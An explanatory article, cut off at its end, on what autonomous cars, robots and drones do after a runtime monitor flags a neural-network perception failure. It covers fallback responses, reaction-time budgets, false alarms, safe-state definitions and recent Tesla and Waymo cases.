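# What happens after a monitor detects AI failure: safe states, backup systems and handover to people

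## Monitors, alarms and the possible responses

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task with little or no human control, such as a self-driving car, a delivery drone or a warehouse robot. Many of these machines use neural networks, especially to interpret camera images. A neural network learns from examples, and its makers cannot list in advance the situations in which it will fail. Many designs therefore include a monitor, a component that checks the network during operation and raises an alarm when its output seems unreliable or unsafe. The alarm does not prevent harm by itself. Recovery is everything the system does next to prevent harm and, if possible, continue the task.

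In a car that navigates by camera, a neural network labels every part of each image as road, pavement, vehicle or pedestrian, and other software uses the labels to choose a path and a speed. The labelling is an AI function, meaning a task that a machine-learned component performs within a larger system. One evening, glare from the low sun hides a broken-down lorry, and the network labels that part of the image as open road. If the safeguards work, the monitor raises an alarm, some part of the system selects a response, and the brakes, the steering or a human driver carry it out. If any of these steps fails or comes too late, the car hits the lorry.

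### Why a working network gives no error message

Cameras fail in familiar ways, such as pixels sticking at one value, images becoming noisy, or frames no longer arriving. Engineers have long had methods for detecting these faults, and the remedy is often to retune the sensor or use a spare.

In the glare, by contrast, every part of the car works as its makers intended. The camera delivers an image, the processor does its arithmetic correctly, and the labels come out in the right format, but the labels are wrong. Ordinary software reports an error when it meets a condition that a programmer has forbidden. No programmer specified what a lorry looks like against the sun, so the network has broken no rule. The car also has no correct answer to compare with the network's, since it would not need the network if it had one.

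A network's confidence score can be high even when its answer is wrong. Image classifiers usually end in a step called softmax, which turns the raw score z of each class into a share, p = exp(z) / Σ exp(z), so that the shares add up to one. If three classes have raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, the first receives about 98 per cent. But softmax only rescales the scores, and the shares must add up to one even when none of the classes fits. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network whose training data had no class for dogs. The network cannot give the right answer, and it can give a wrong one with high confidence.

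Models also make mistakes on familiar kinds of input. The best image classifier that Ferreira and colleagues cite scored about 91 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test collection, so it got roughly one image in eleven wrong even though the images were much like those it had learned from. Equipment checks do not catch such mistakes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, that a robot can grasp the wrong cup without setting off any alarm for stale data, overheating or lost calibration.

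### What monitors check

The network's output does not show when it is wrong, so a monitor has to look for signs of mistakes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British defence laboratory Dstl, sort monitors by whether they watch the environment, the internal state of the learned component or its behaviour.

A monitor can check the main network's input. One way is to use an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unlike those the main network was trained on. The glare might well trigger such a check. But a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that most detectors of unfamiliar data missed many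 real errors and raised many false alarms.

Other monitors measure uncertainty within the network itself. In a popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, the system runs the same image several times, switching off a different random set of the network's units each time. If the labels change from run to run, the network is uncertain about the image. The repeated runs take computing time. Methods that provably measure uncertainty are too slow for a moving vehicle, and the approximations are either still too slow or not dependable enough for safety. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a variant that alters the input instead of the network, changing the features that mattered most to the prediction and counting how often the prediction stays the same.

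A monitor can also test whether the output makes sense. Vehicles do not vanish and reappear between successive frames, so a label that flickers is suspect. A laser scanner offers a stronger check, because reflections from the back of a lorry ahead contradict the label "open road". This works well for checking geometry but poorly for checking meaning, such as whether a shape of a certain size is a person.

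The oldest kind of monitor enforces a safety limit without using the network's output, such as braking when the nearest obstacle is closer than the braking distance. Engineers can verify such a rule thoroughly. But the laser that measures the distance cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow a little. A car that stopped for everything would be of little use, and a subtler rule soon requires the output of the network it was meant to check.

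Monitors in real use can miss the conditions they are meant to detect. Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD relies on cameras alone, and its software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the American road-safety regulator, covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, in an estimated fleet of 2.4 million vehicles. In the crashes that the investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions, such as glare, that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine incidents. Because the investigation started from crashes, it cannot show how often the monitor worked. NHTSA has moved the case to a further stage of analysis and has not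 made a final finding.

### The possible responses

If the alarm comes in time, the mildest response is to continue with restrictions. The car slows down, leaves a larger gap and stops changing lanes. This suits an alarm that signals a problem without identifying it, because most errors are less serious at lower speed. It depends on the network still working well enough for the easier task.

A more ambitious response is to repair the input or the output. Software can remove haze from an image or fill in damaged pixels, and a sharper sensor can re-examine the doubtful area. If the network cannot reliably tell a car from a truck, the system can use the broader label "vehicle" and still brake. These repairs depend on knowing the cause of the error. They can also be wrong, since filled-in pixels are guesses and may leave out a truck that is really there. Cleaning the image does not help with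 the dog that belongs to no known class, and Ferreira and colleagues advise that recovery in such cases should not rely on getting a better estimate.

The system can instead switch to a backup, such as a spare sensor, a second network or a simpler controller that does not use the suspect output. Ferreira and colleagues call switching to a simpler controller the most straightforward and widely used approach. They add that it is hard to apply to camera perception, because the simpler controller still needs some way to locate the road and the pedestrians.

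The two remaining responses give up on the AI function altogether. The car can enter a safe state, in which the risk stays acceptable without the failed function. This usually means stopping, although stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous. The car can also hand the task to a person, which is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction. In complex systems that depend on vision, emergency braking and handover to the driver are often the defaults because nothing better is available.

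A system can combine these responses. A car may slow down while it alerts the driver to take over, then stop if the driver doesn't. Gao and colleagues describe a "fallback ladder", which ranks the responses by preference. The system uses the highest-ranked response that does not depend on the failed component. To avoid the same dependence, Bloomfield and colleagues build the recovery actions in their example from conventional software, which engineers know how to test and verify.

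A system can choose the wrong response even when the alarm is right. Braking hard for the glare may keep the car from hitting the lorry ahead but put it at risk of being hit by the one behind. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robots that plan and act on instructions, therefore treats selecting a response as a separate step between monitoring and recovery. It reports that some systems now check a proposed response before executing it.

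### Three outcomes of recovery

Gao and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that can all be called recovery. Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazard, as when a car stops on the hard shoulder. Task recovery restores the conditions under which the system can pursue its goal. Task resumption means that the system actually continues the task. Reaching one of these outcomes does not guarantee the next.

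The car on the hard shoulder has achieved only safe-state recovery. The low sun is still dazzling its camera, so the same error could recur within seconds if the car pulled out again. The trip becomes possible again when the sun sets or a driver takes the wheel, but it has not yet resumed. The car needs fresh observations before it can merge, because its old plan refers to traffic that has moved on. Restarting the software would restore the program but leave the car on the hard shoulder.

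The distinction matters for judging the responses. A successful repair of the image may keep the car going without interruption. An emergency stop aims only at the first outcome and leaves the other two to somebody else. For some machines, stopping does not guarantee even the first outcome. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and one that cuts its power may drop what it is carrying.

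### Why detection gets more attention than recovery

Research has concentrated on detecting failures. Ferreira and colleagues found that in most studies of monitors for machine learning the alarm is no more than "a basic flag", and that researchers usually do not investigate what should follow it. This is partly because detectors are easier to test. A researcher can test a detector on a collection of labelled images by counting hits, misses and false alarms, but testing a recovery requires a vehicle or at least a simulator, in which the response changes what happens next.

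The survey describes some exceptions. Stocco and colleagues ran the same simulated drives with and without a monitor, so they could count both the failures avoided and the needless interventions. Cofer and colleagues simulated aircraft taxiing, and their monitoring system prevented every runway exit that the neural network would have caused in their experimental data.

Work from September and October 2026 moves somewhat away from the older habit of evaluating monitors without measuring what happens after the alarm, mainly for robots that handle objects. *ReAP* (2026) still follows that habit. It presents a new robot monitor and scores it on three main measures, which are detection accuracy, how early it warns and how well it avoids false alarms. None of these depends on what happens after the alarm. *RESCUE* (2026) makes the same observation about several earlier robot monitors.

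*RoboMonitor* (2026) connects the monitor to recovery routines that its designers fixed in advance. In 40 trials of a real robot packing reels, 18 failures occurred. The monitor detected 15 and the robot recovered from 13, so detection and recovery together succeeded in 72 per cent of failures, which is lower than the success rate of either step alone. With only 18 failures, the true rate could plausibly lie between a half and nearly nine in ten. *FRAMES* (2026) gives a humanoid robot more freedom. After a failure, a planning component can retry the skill with new settings, choose a different movement, let go of an unstable object or gather more observations.

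*RESCUE* tests the value of an alarm most directly, by comparing what happens when a robot carries on and when it attempts recovery. In one set of 66 simulated failures, 14 contained a tested moment that met the criterion for recoverability if the robot continued, and 33 did if it attempted recovery. For the other half, the results suggest that even a perfectly timed alarm would not have helped with the recovery method available.

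Researchers have begun to test recovery properly, but under forgiving conditions. A robot that drops a reel can often pick it up again, but a car that misreads the road at speed may not get a second attempt. Even for robots, Gao and colleagues list the connection between safety, restored conditions and resumption as an open problem. They propose that researchers start competing methods from identical failed states and follow each one until the robot resumes the task, receives help or has good reason to stop. Nobody would reset the scene in between, and researchers would count all human assistance.

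## How much time recovery has, and what false alarms cost

The car approaching the lorry has only seconds to recover. Detection, decision and action must all finish before the harm would occur, so a slow detector leaves less time to decide and act.

### When the clock starts

Car engineers already work with time budgets of this kind. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and react to it within this interval. Suppose a faulty pedal sensor makes an electric car surge forward, and the surge becomes dangerous after 200 milliseconds. A circuit that detects the fault within 50 milliseconds and cuts the current within another 50 leaves a margin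 of at least 100 milliseconds.

The definition assumes that the fault starts at a particular moment, as when a wire breaks. But the glare on the camera builds up as the sun sinks, and the network may switch between "lorry" and "open road" for several frames before it settles on the wrong answer. The network's weakness dates from its training, so if the clock started then, it would run out before the car left the factory. Starting the clock at the first wrong label would often be too early, because a wrong label for something 400 metres away does no harm yet. The glare may not even count as a fault, since every component works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind.

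Counting backwards from the harm is more practical. The lorry's position determines the last point at which full braking can still stop the car in time, and the alarm and the decision must both come before the car reaches that point. The time available depends on speed, distance and the grip of the tyres, so the same wrong label can leave ten seconds on an empty road and almost none in dense traffic.

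### A braking example

In an illustrative example, a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards an obstacle 100 metres ahead. Its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so it needs 900/12 = 75 metres to stop. That leaves 25 metres, or about 0.8 seconds, to detect the problem and decide what to do.

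If the delay t is longer, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of √(v² − 2a(d − vt)), where d is the distance to the obstacle at the start.

| What happens before braking | Total delay | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system detects the problem and brakes at once | 0.5 s | 15 m | Stops after 90 m |
| The system takes a further 1 s to confirm the alarm | 1.5 s | 45 m | Hits at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) |
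| A person takes 2.5 s to react instead | 3.0 s | 90 m | Hits at about 28 m/s (100 km/h) |

One second of checking turns a safe stop into a serious crash. In the last case, the car has only 10 metres to brake, which removes about an eighth of its kinetic energy. The 2.5-second takeover time is an assumption, and real times vary widely between people and situations.

Speed affects the result more than any of these delays. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs only 33 metres to brake. With the full three-second delay, it would stop after about 93 metres, just short of the obstacle. A system that slows down at the first sign of a problem therefore has more time to make a slower but better decision.

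It can also slow down while it checks. Suppose the car in the second case brakes gently, at 2 metres per second every second, during the extra second it spends confirming the alarm. If the alarm is correct and the car then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at about 10.6 metres per second instead of 15.5. If the alarm is false, the passengers feel a mild slowing and the drivers behind have little to react to.

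### Why systems do not act on every alarm

Braking fully at the first alarm would be the fastest response, but it works only if false alarms are very rare. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the frames that the network has labelled correctly, and the camera delivers 10 frames a second. If the errors were independent, the car would have a false alarm every two seconds on average.

A false alarm rate of 5 per cent is not unusually high. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, built two simple monitors for an image classifier and, to be cautious, set the threshold so that each discarded 30 per cent of the training images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One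 of their monitors measures four properties of each image, such as brightness and saturation, and rejects the image if any of them falls outside its usual range. The researchers give 1 per cent as an example of the share of each property's distribution to treat as extreme. With four such cut-offs, the monitor can reject several per cent of ordinary images.

The problem is worse because real failures are rare. If the network makes a dangerous mistake in one frame in a thousand, then 100,000 frames contain 100 mistakes. A monitor that caught all 100 but also rejected 5 per cent of the good frames would raise about 5,000 false alarms. If the system braked at every alarm, about 98 per cent of its braking would be unnecessary.

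Each needless stop risks a collision from behind, and a driver who has repeatedly taken the wheel for no reason may respond slowly when the alarm is real. Designers therefore filter the alarms, usually by making the system wait until the monitor has rejected several frames. The Uber automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a one-second delay before emergency braking because its developers feared false alarms.

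Under the same assumption of independence, a filter that waits for three rejected frames in a row increases the average gap between false alarms from two seconds to about 14 minutes. A filter that waits for five increases it to almost four days of continuous driving, which makes false alarms tolerable. However, the three-frame filter delays the response by 0.2 seconds and the five-frame filter by 0.4 seconds, and the car in the braking example had about 0.3 seconds to spare. It still stops 4 metres short of the obstacle with the three-frame filter, but hits it at about 5 metres per second with the five-frame filter.

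Real errors are not independent, which weakens the case for filtering. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so a patch of wet road that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger one in the next nine. These bursts start less often than once every two seconds, but many last long enough to pass through the filter. The calculation that gave four days between false alarms therefore does not hold, yet the filter still adds its full delay. Designers have to measure the false-alarm rate on long recorded drives, with the filter in place.

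Filtering delays true alarms by more than the minimum if the monitor is imperfect. A monitor that recognises a real failure in 80 per cent of frames will sometimes miss one, and the count then starts again. On average it needs about ten frames, or a second, to produce five rejections in a row. A rule such as "four of the last six frames" tolerates some missed frames but lets more false alarms through.

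### Three measures of a monitor's worth

A monitor that never raised an alarm would cause no needless stops, and one that always did would miss nothing. To judge the monitors in between, engineers need to measure the benefit and the cost together. Guerin and colleagues start with two scores for what happens after the network has processed an image. The safety return adds up how safe the following moments are, and the mission return adds up how much progress the system makes with its task. The researchers compare the network alone, the network with its monitor and an imaginary network that never errs. Three measures follow, each averaged over many situations:

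- Safety gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return of the network alone, or the hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is the safety return of the perfect network minus the safety return with the monitor, or the hazard that remains.
- Availability loss, which the paper calls availability cost, is the mission return of the network alone minus the mission return with the monitor, or the useful work that the monitor prevents.

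Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network. Availability loss is not tied to either, so two monitors can remove the same amount of hazard but reduce availability by very different amounts.

Guerin and colleagues computed the measures for a car in a driving simulator. The car drives down a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor triggers an emergency stop if the image loses contrast or if the detections change implausibly between frames, as when an object suddenly appears in front of the car. The researchers ran 53 simulations with 12 kinds of image disturbance, including smoke, rain and sun flare.

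First they scored the monitor frame by frame on whether it spotted the network's errors. The safety gain was 0.187, the residual hazard 0.060 and the availability loss 0.065, so the monitor seemed to remove three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. Then they scored the same monitor on whether the car hit the pedestrian and how long it kept moving. The safety gain fell to 0.075, the residual hazard rose to 0.075 and the availability loss rose to 0.800. Without the monitor, 15 per cent of the runs would have ended in a collision, and the monitor prevented half of these.

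In the simulation, each run ended when the car made an emergency stop, so a single early false alarm lost the whole remaining journey. A real car could drive on, so it would lose less. The simulated car also stopped instantly, with no braking distance, so even a late alarm could prevent a collision. A real car with the same monitor might have avoided fewer collisions. There were also few collisions, only about eight in 53 runs (15 per cent). The experiment gives no general estimate of what monitors achieve, but it shows how far a frame-by-frame score can mislead.

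False alarms can also reduce safety. In another of the paper's examples, a drone that has lost its position must find somewhere to land in a city. A network proposes landing areas, and the monitor rejects those that seem to contain a road or a building. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be over a busy street. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when each proposed area was scored separately. The gain fell to 0.108 and the residual hazard rose to 0.212 when the scoring used the place where the drone actually landed. In some cases the gain was negative, because the monitor had rejected a good landing area and left only worse ones.

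For their runway study, Dario and colleagues simplify the three measures to shares of images. Safety gain is the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share of dangerous images that it accepts, and availability loss is the share of safe images that it rejects. This makes monitors easy to compare. But the researchers score each image separately, so the results don't show whether a run of rejections would have come early enough for the pilots or the aircraft to act.

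### Missed failures: Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Residual hazard is hard to observe on public roads, because a failure that the monitor misses leaves no alarm to count. Often people learn of the failure only when a passenger, the police or the operator's own staff notice what the vehicle did. This happened repeatedly in 2026 to Waymo, the American company that runs the largest driverless taxi service. Its cars had started carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025.

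*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 entries into closed work zones that led to the recall. The first was in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more such events followed there on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way.

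In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were travelling to San Francisco in a Waymo robotaxi when it reached a work zone with signs, lights and police in the distance. Slade told a local television station that the car sped up and that police chased it before it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

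Waymo's report says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception error that some monitor would need to catch. If the car recognises the zone but steers into it to avoid something else, the error is in its decision. Waymo left blank the form's fields for the cause and for any warning that can occur, so the report does not show whether an onboard monitor raised an alarm in any of the 13 cases. It does show that the cars could enter these zones and continue at speed, so any alarm that was raised did not lead to a timely recovery.

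Another Waymo recall from the same spring more clearly involved a failure of response, which a better detector would not have fixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross, then slowed but did not always stop.

When the cars did not recover by themselves, Waymo had to intervene across the fleet. Its safety committee met on 20 April, nine days after the first Phoenix event and one day after the next five, and restricted freeway driving until the company had put countermeasures in place. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, the day after the seven entries. A fleet-wide restriction protects future passengers but comes too late to help a car already among the cones. It also reduces availability more than any other response here, because it removes every freeway trip, including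 the great majority that would have met no closed lane.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning to the freeways on 25 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. It also reduced speed when the car detected that it might be in such a zone. Slowing on suspicion alone gives the car more time, as gentle braking did in the example. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one.

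Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes after 1 October. Three of them happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed the conditions under which its cars operate so that they would encounter fewer closures. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The two accounts may describe separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong.

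A different kind of failure occurred on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind them, often so that crews can clear debris or an accident. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

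On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. The department called the vehicles "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. It noted that the November incidents had come after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Its cars still carried passengers on ordinary streets, and it continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

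Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers about 4,500 vehicles and concerns the closed freeway lanes. The other concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand, and it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had completed the software update for junctions on 6 November but was still developing the freeway fix when it announced the recalls. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

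Nobody can calculate a failure rate or the residual hazard from these incidents, because the June report counts the entries but not the closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly. The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety, because there were so few events and each one could have put a car among people working on foot. California requires evidence that the cars can detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards and respond to them properly. In late November 2026 the state's restriction was still in force, and Waymo had not yet shown the authorities that its next software update solved the problem.

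## What counts as a safe state

A car that notices a closed lane in good time should still end up in a safe state, where the risk stays acceptable without the failed function.

The definition requires the risk to stay acceptable, so a drone hovering with two minutes of battery left is not in a safe state. The risk must also be acceptable without the failed function, so a car is not yet safe while it moves slowly towards the hard shoulder under the control of the network that has just mistaken a lorry for open road. The risk does not have to be zero, since another driver can hit even a parked car. The definition also doesn't specify whose risk counts. An abrupt stop may protect the passengers but endanger a motorcyclist behind them, so anyone who claims that a state is safe should specify for whom and for how long.

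### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by stopping its normal function and going to a safe state. On many trains, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them and stops the train without any decision by the driver or a computer.

A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function for a required time after a failure. An aeroplane's flight controls have to work this way, because switching them off in mid-air would be fatal.

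A car often needs some fail-operational equipment to reach a safe state, and how much it needs depends on where it will stop. The car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), can stop in its lane in 5 seconds and 75 metres. If it slows at 2 metres per second every second while moving to the hard shoulder, it takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. Steering, brakes and power must then keep working for three times as long, as must enough perception to detect the edge of the road and the traffic beside the car. If the failed part is the network that finds the road, the car may be unable to reach the hard shoulder, even though that is the better place to stop.

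Some failures do not require a stop. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), a paper by an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, allows a car with redundant equipment to finish its trip, perhaps at a lower speed or only on certain types of road.

### The minimal risk condition

For road vehicles, the safe state is usually called the minimal risk condition. It is, roughly, the stopped state a vehicle is brought to when its trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that brings it there is the minimal risk manoeuvre. The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, the document in which the engineering body SAE defines its levels of driving automation. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must take over when the car signals. At level 4, it doesn't need a person to take over within the conditions its makers designed it for, and at level 5 it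 doesn't need one anywhere.

The word "minimal" is stronger than the definition behind it. The first version of BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Five months later, the second version required only a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, which almost any stop does when the alternative is driving blind at 108 km/h.

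The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium divides stops into two kinds. In a "park vehicle" stop, the car can still steer, brake and detect objects well enough to leave the traffic lane. In a "stop-in-path", it comes to a controlled halt where it is. The group prefers parking, but it lists cases in which stopping in the lane is better or is the only option, including a broken axle, a flooded road, conflicting sensor readings and a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once. A car on reserve power in stop-and-go traffic may also run out of power before it reaches the roadside.

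An international standard from 2024, ISO 23793-1, has the same two basic types, a stop in the traffic lane and a stop on the shoulder. According to iTeh Standards (2024), a standards distributor, the standard also contains rules for choosing and switching between them.

J3016 sets no test for whether a particular stop is good enough. It lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the failure, so a car that can only stop in its lane satisfies the definition by doing so. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that this makes level 4 circular. A level 4 system is defined as one that reaches a minimal risk condition without human help. If that condition is whatever state the system can manage, every system always reaches it and would count as level 4. Level 3 would disappear, even though its standard example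 has long been a car that merely stops when the driver fails to respond.

Smith proposes to split the term. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its automated driving system. The expected condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, whatever the automated system is capable of. He applies the two terms to three cases:

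| Event | Attainable condition | Expected condition | Has the automated driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

After the deer strike, the car stops in its lane because it can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, even though the wheels, the engine and the road would have allowed it to get there. Smith calls this a failure, but he does not think every such failure deserves blame, since engineers plan for some failures and accept them. His standard also makes no allowance for poor design. A car without adequate backup power has the same expected condition but does not reach it.

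The glare on the camera resembles the deer strike. The car is mechanically sound, and the shoulder may be clear. If the car has to stop in its lane because its perception is unreliable, that is a failure of the automated driving system under Smith's definition, even if stopping was the best option left.

Smith concedes that the proposal's weak point is the boundary between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either, especially in a car designed for automation from the start.

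### What the UN rules require

Binding rules leave manufacturers nearly as much discretion as J3016 does. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, with a driver on board, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It defines a minimum risk manoeuvre as a procedure "aimed at minimising risks in traffic". The system must perform one if the driver does not respond to its request to take over (a transition demand), or after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. A single failed sensor does not count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation.

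The regulation's examples of possible stopping areas include the emergency lane and the hard shoulder, but also the slowest lane of traffic and the car's own lane.

UNECE treats emergency manoeuvres separately from minimum risk manoeuvres. An emergency manoeuvre is for a collision that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². In the braking example, the car reaches that point after a third of a second, when the obstacle is 90 metres away. A minimum risk manoeuvre is for ending a trip, which is a slower process. The car may need both in the glare example, first braking hard for the lorry and then getting out of the traffic.

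On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a documented argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The rules are also meant to prevent a patchwork of national approaches, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs lists the two texts that make up the rules as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

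The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more modest than "minimal" and probably more accurate. They specify when a system must reach this condition, but not how or where, according to a summary of proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

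This freedom affects what regulators will learn from manufacturers' reports. Manufacturers must report cases where a system needed to reach the condition and failed. SAE pointed out in an April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text did not require a report when a car reached the condition in an "unsafe place", which the regulation does not define, or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a success.

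The draft also required a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", which might fill the gap. This more general requirement comes close to Smith's expected condition, because a careful driver in a working car would normally leave the lane before stopping. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry association, objected that nobody has defined a measurable baseline for such a driver. The objection has some force, but a rule that named one stopping place for every road would often be wrong, even though compliance would be easy to measure.

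China's regulation may be more specific than the global draft. China's representative told a UNECE working party in January 2026 that the regulation would follow the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs.

### Where stopping is not enough

The rules for cars assume that the vehicle ends up stationary. On a motorway, a stationary car is safe only if the drivers behind can react to it in time. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 150 metres to stop. If that driver cannot change lanes, they must recognise from at least that far away that the car ahead is not moving.

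The risk also grows with time. A collision could hurt the passengers, the people in the vehicles behind or anyone who comes to help. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 vehicles an hour come up behind the stopped car and that each has one chance in 100,000 of hitting it. The risk of a collision is below 0.1 per cent after five minutes and about 1 per cent after an hour. A stop in the lane may therefore be acceptable for the few minutes until the police close the lane, but not for an hour.

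**Aircraft and drones.** An airliner can reach a safe state only on a runway or other suitable ground. If the nearest one is an hour away, its controls, navigation and power must work until then. Once it has landed and left the runway, the people on board and under the flight path are safe indefinitely. A small drone can hover, but only while its battery lasts. With eight minutes of charge and a landing that takes two, it can wait at most six minutes before it must start landing. Stopping the motors may be safe over an empty field but deadly over a street. The risk to people below, who cannot know that a failure has occurred, matters more than the drone's value.

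**Robots that carry things.** A robot arm that loses power may sag or open its gripper. Designers can prevent this with a gripper that stays shut without power and a brake that a spring applies when the current fails. This protects a person standing beneath the load as long as the brake and gripper hold. But if the gripper has closed on someone's hand, the same design keeps the hand trapped. Holding still is also unsafe if the robot is holding a pan of oil over a lit flame, because the oil keeps heating.

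A ship that cuts its engines keeps moving for a long way, and its rudder becomes less effective as it slows. It then drifts with the wind and current. If it drifts at 1 metre per second (about two knots) towards rocks 3.6 kilometres away, the crew has an hour to restore power or get a tow. Far out at sea, the same drift may be harmless for days. In shallow water an anchor can give the crew more time, but in a busy channel the ship endangers other vessels immediately.

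**Software agents.** A software agent is a program that carries out a task by operating other programs, such as a bank's payment service. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's savings, and a monitor halts it after the money has left the old account but before it has reached the new one. The halt prevents further mistakes, but the customer has no access to the money. This may do little harm for a day, but a great deal if the customer then needs the money to pay rent.

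The safe points in such a task are before the first irreversible step and after the last one. Database designers often group several steps into a transaction that either completes as a whole or has no effect. This works inside a system that can reverse its own entries, but not for an email or a payment to another company, which the sender can only try to put right with a correction or a refund. An agent restarted without a reliable record of how far it got may pay twice.

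### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman (2024) bases a study of the crash on two reports Cruise commissioned: an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

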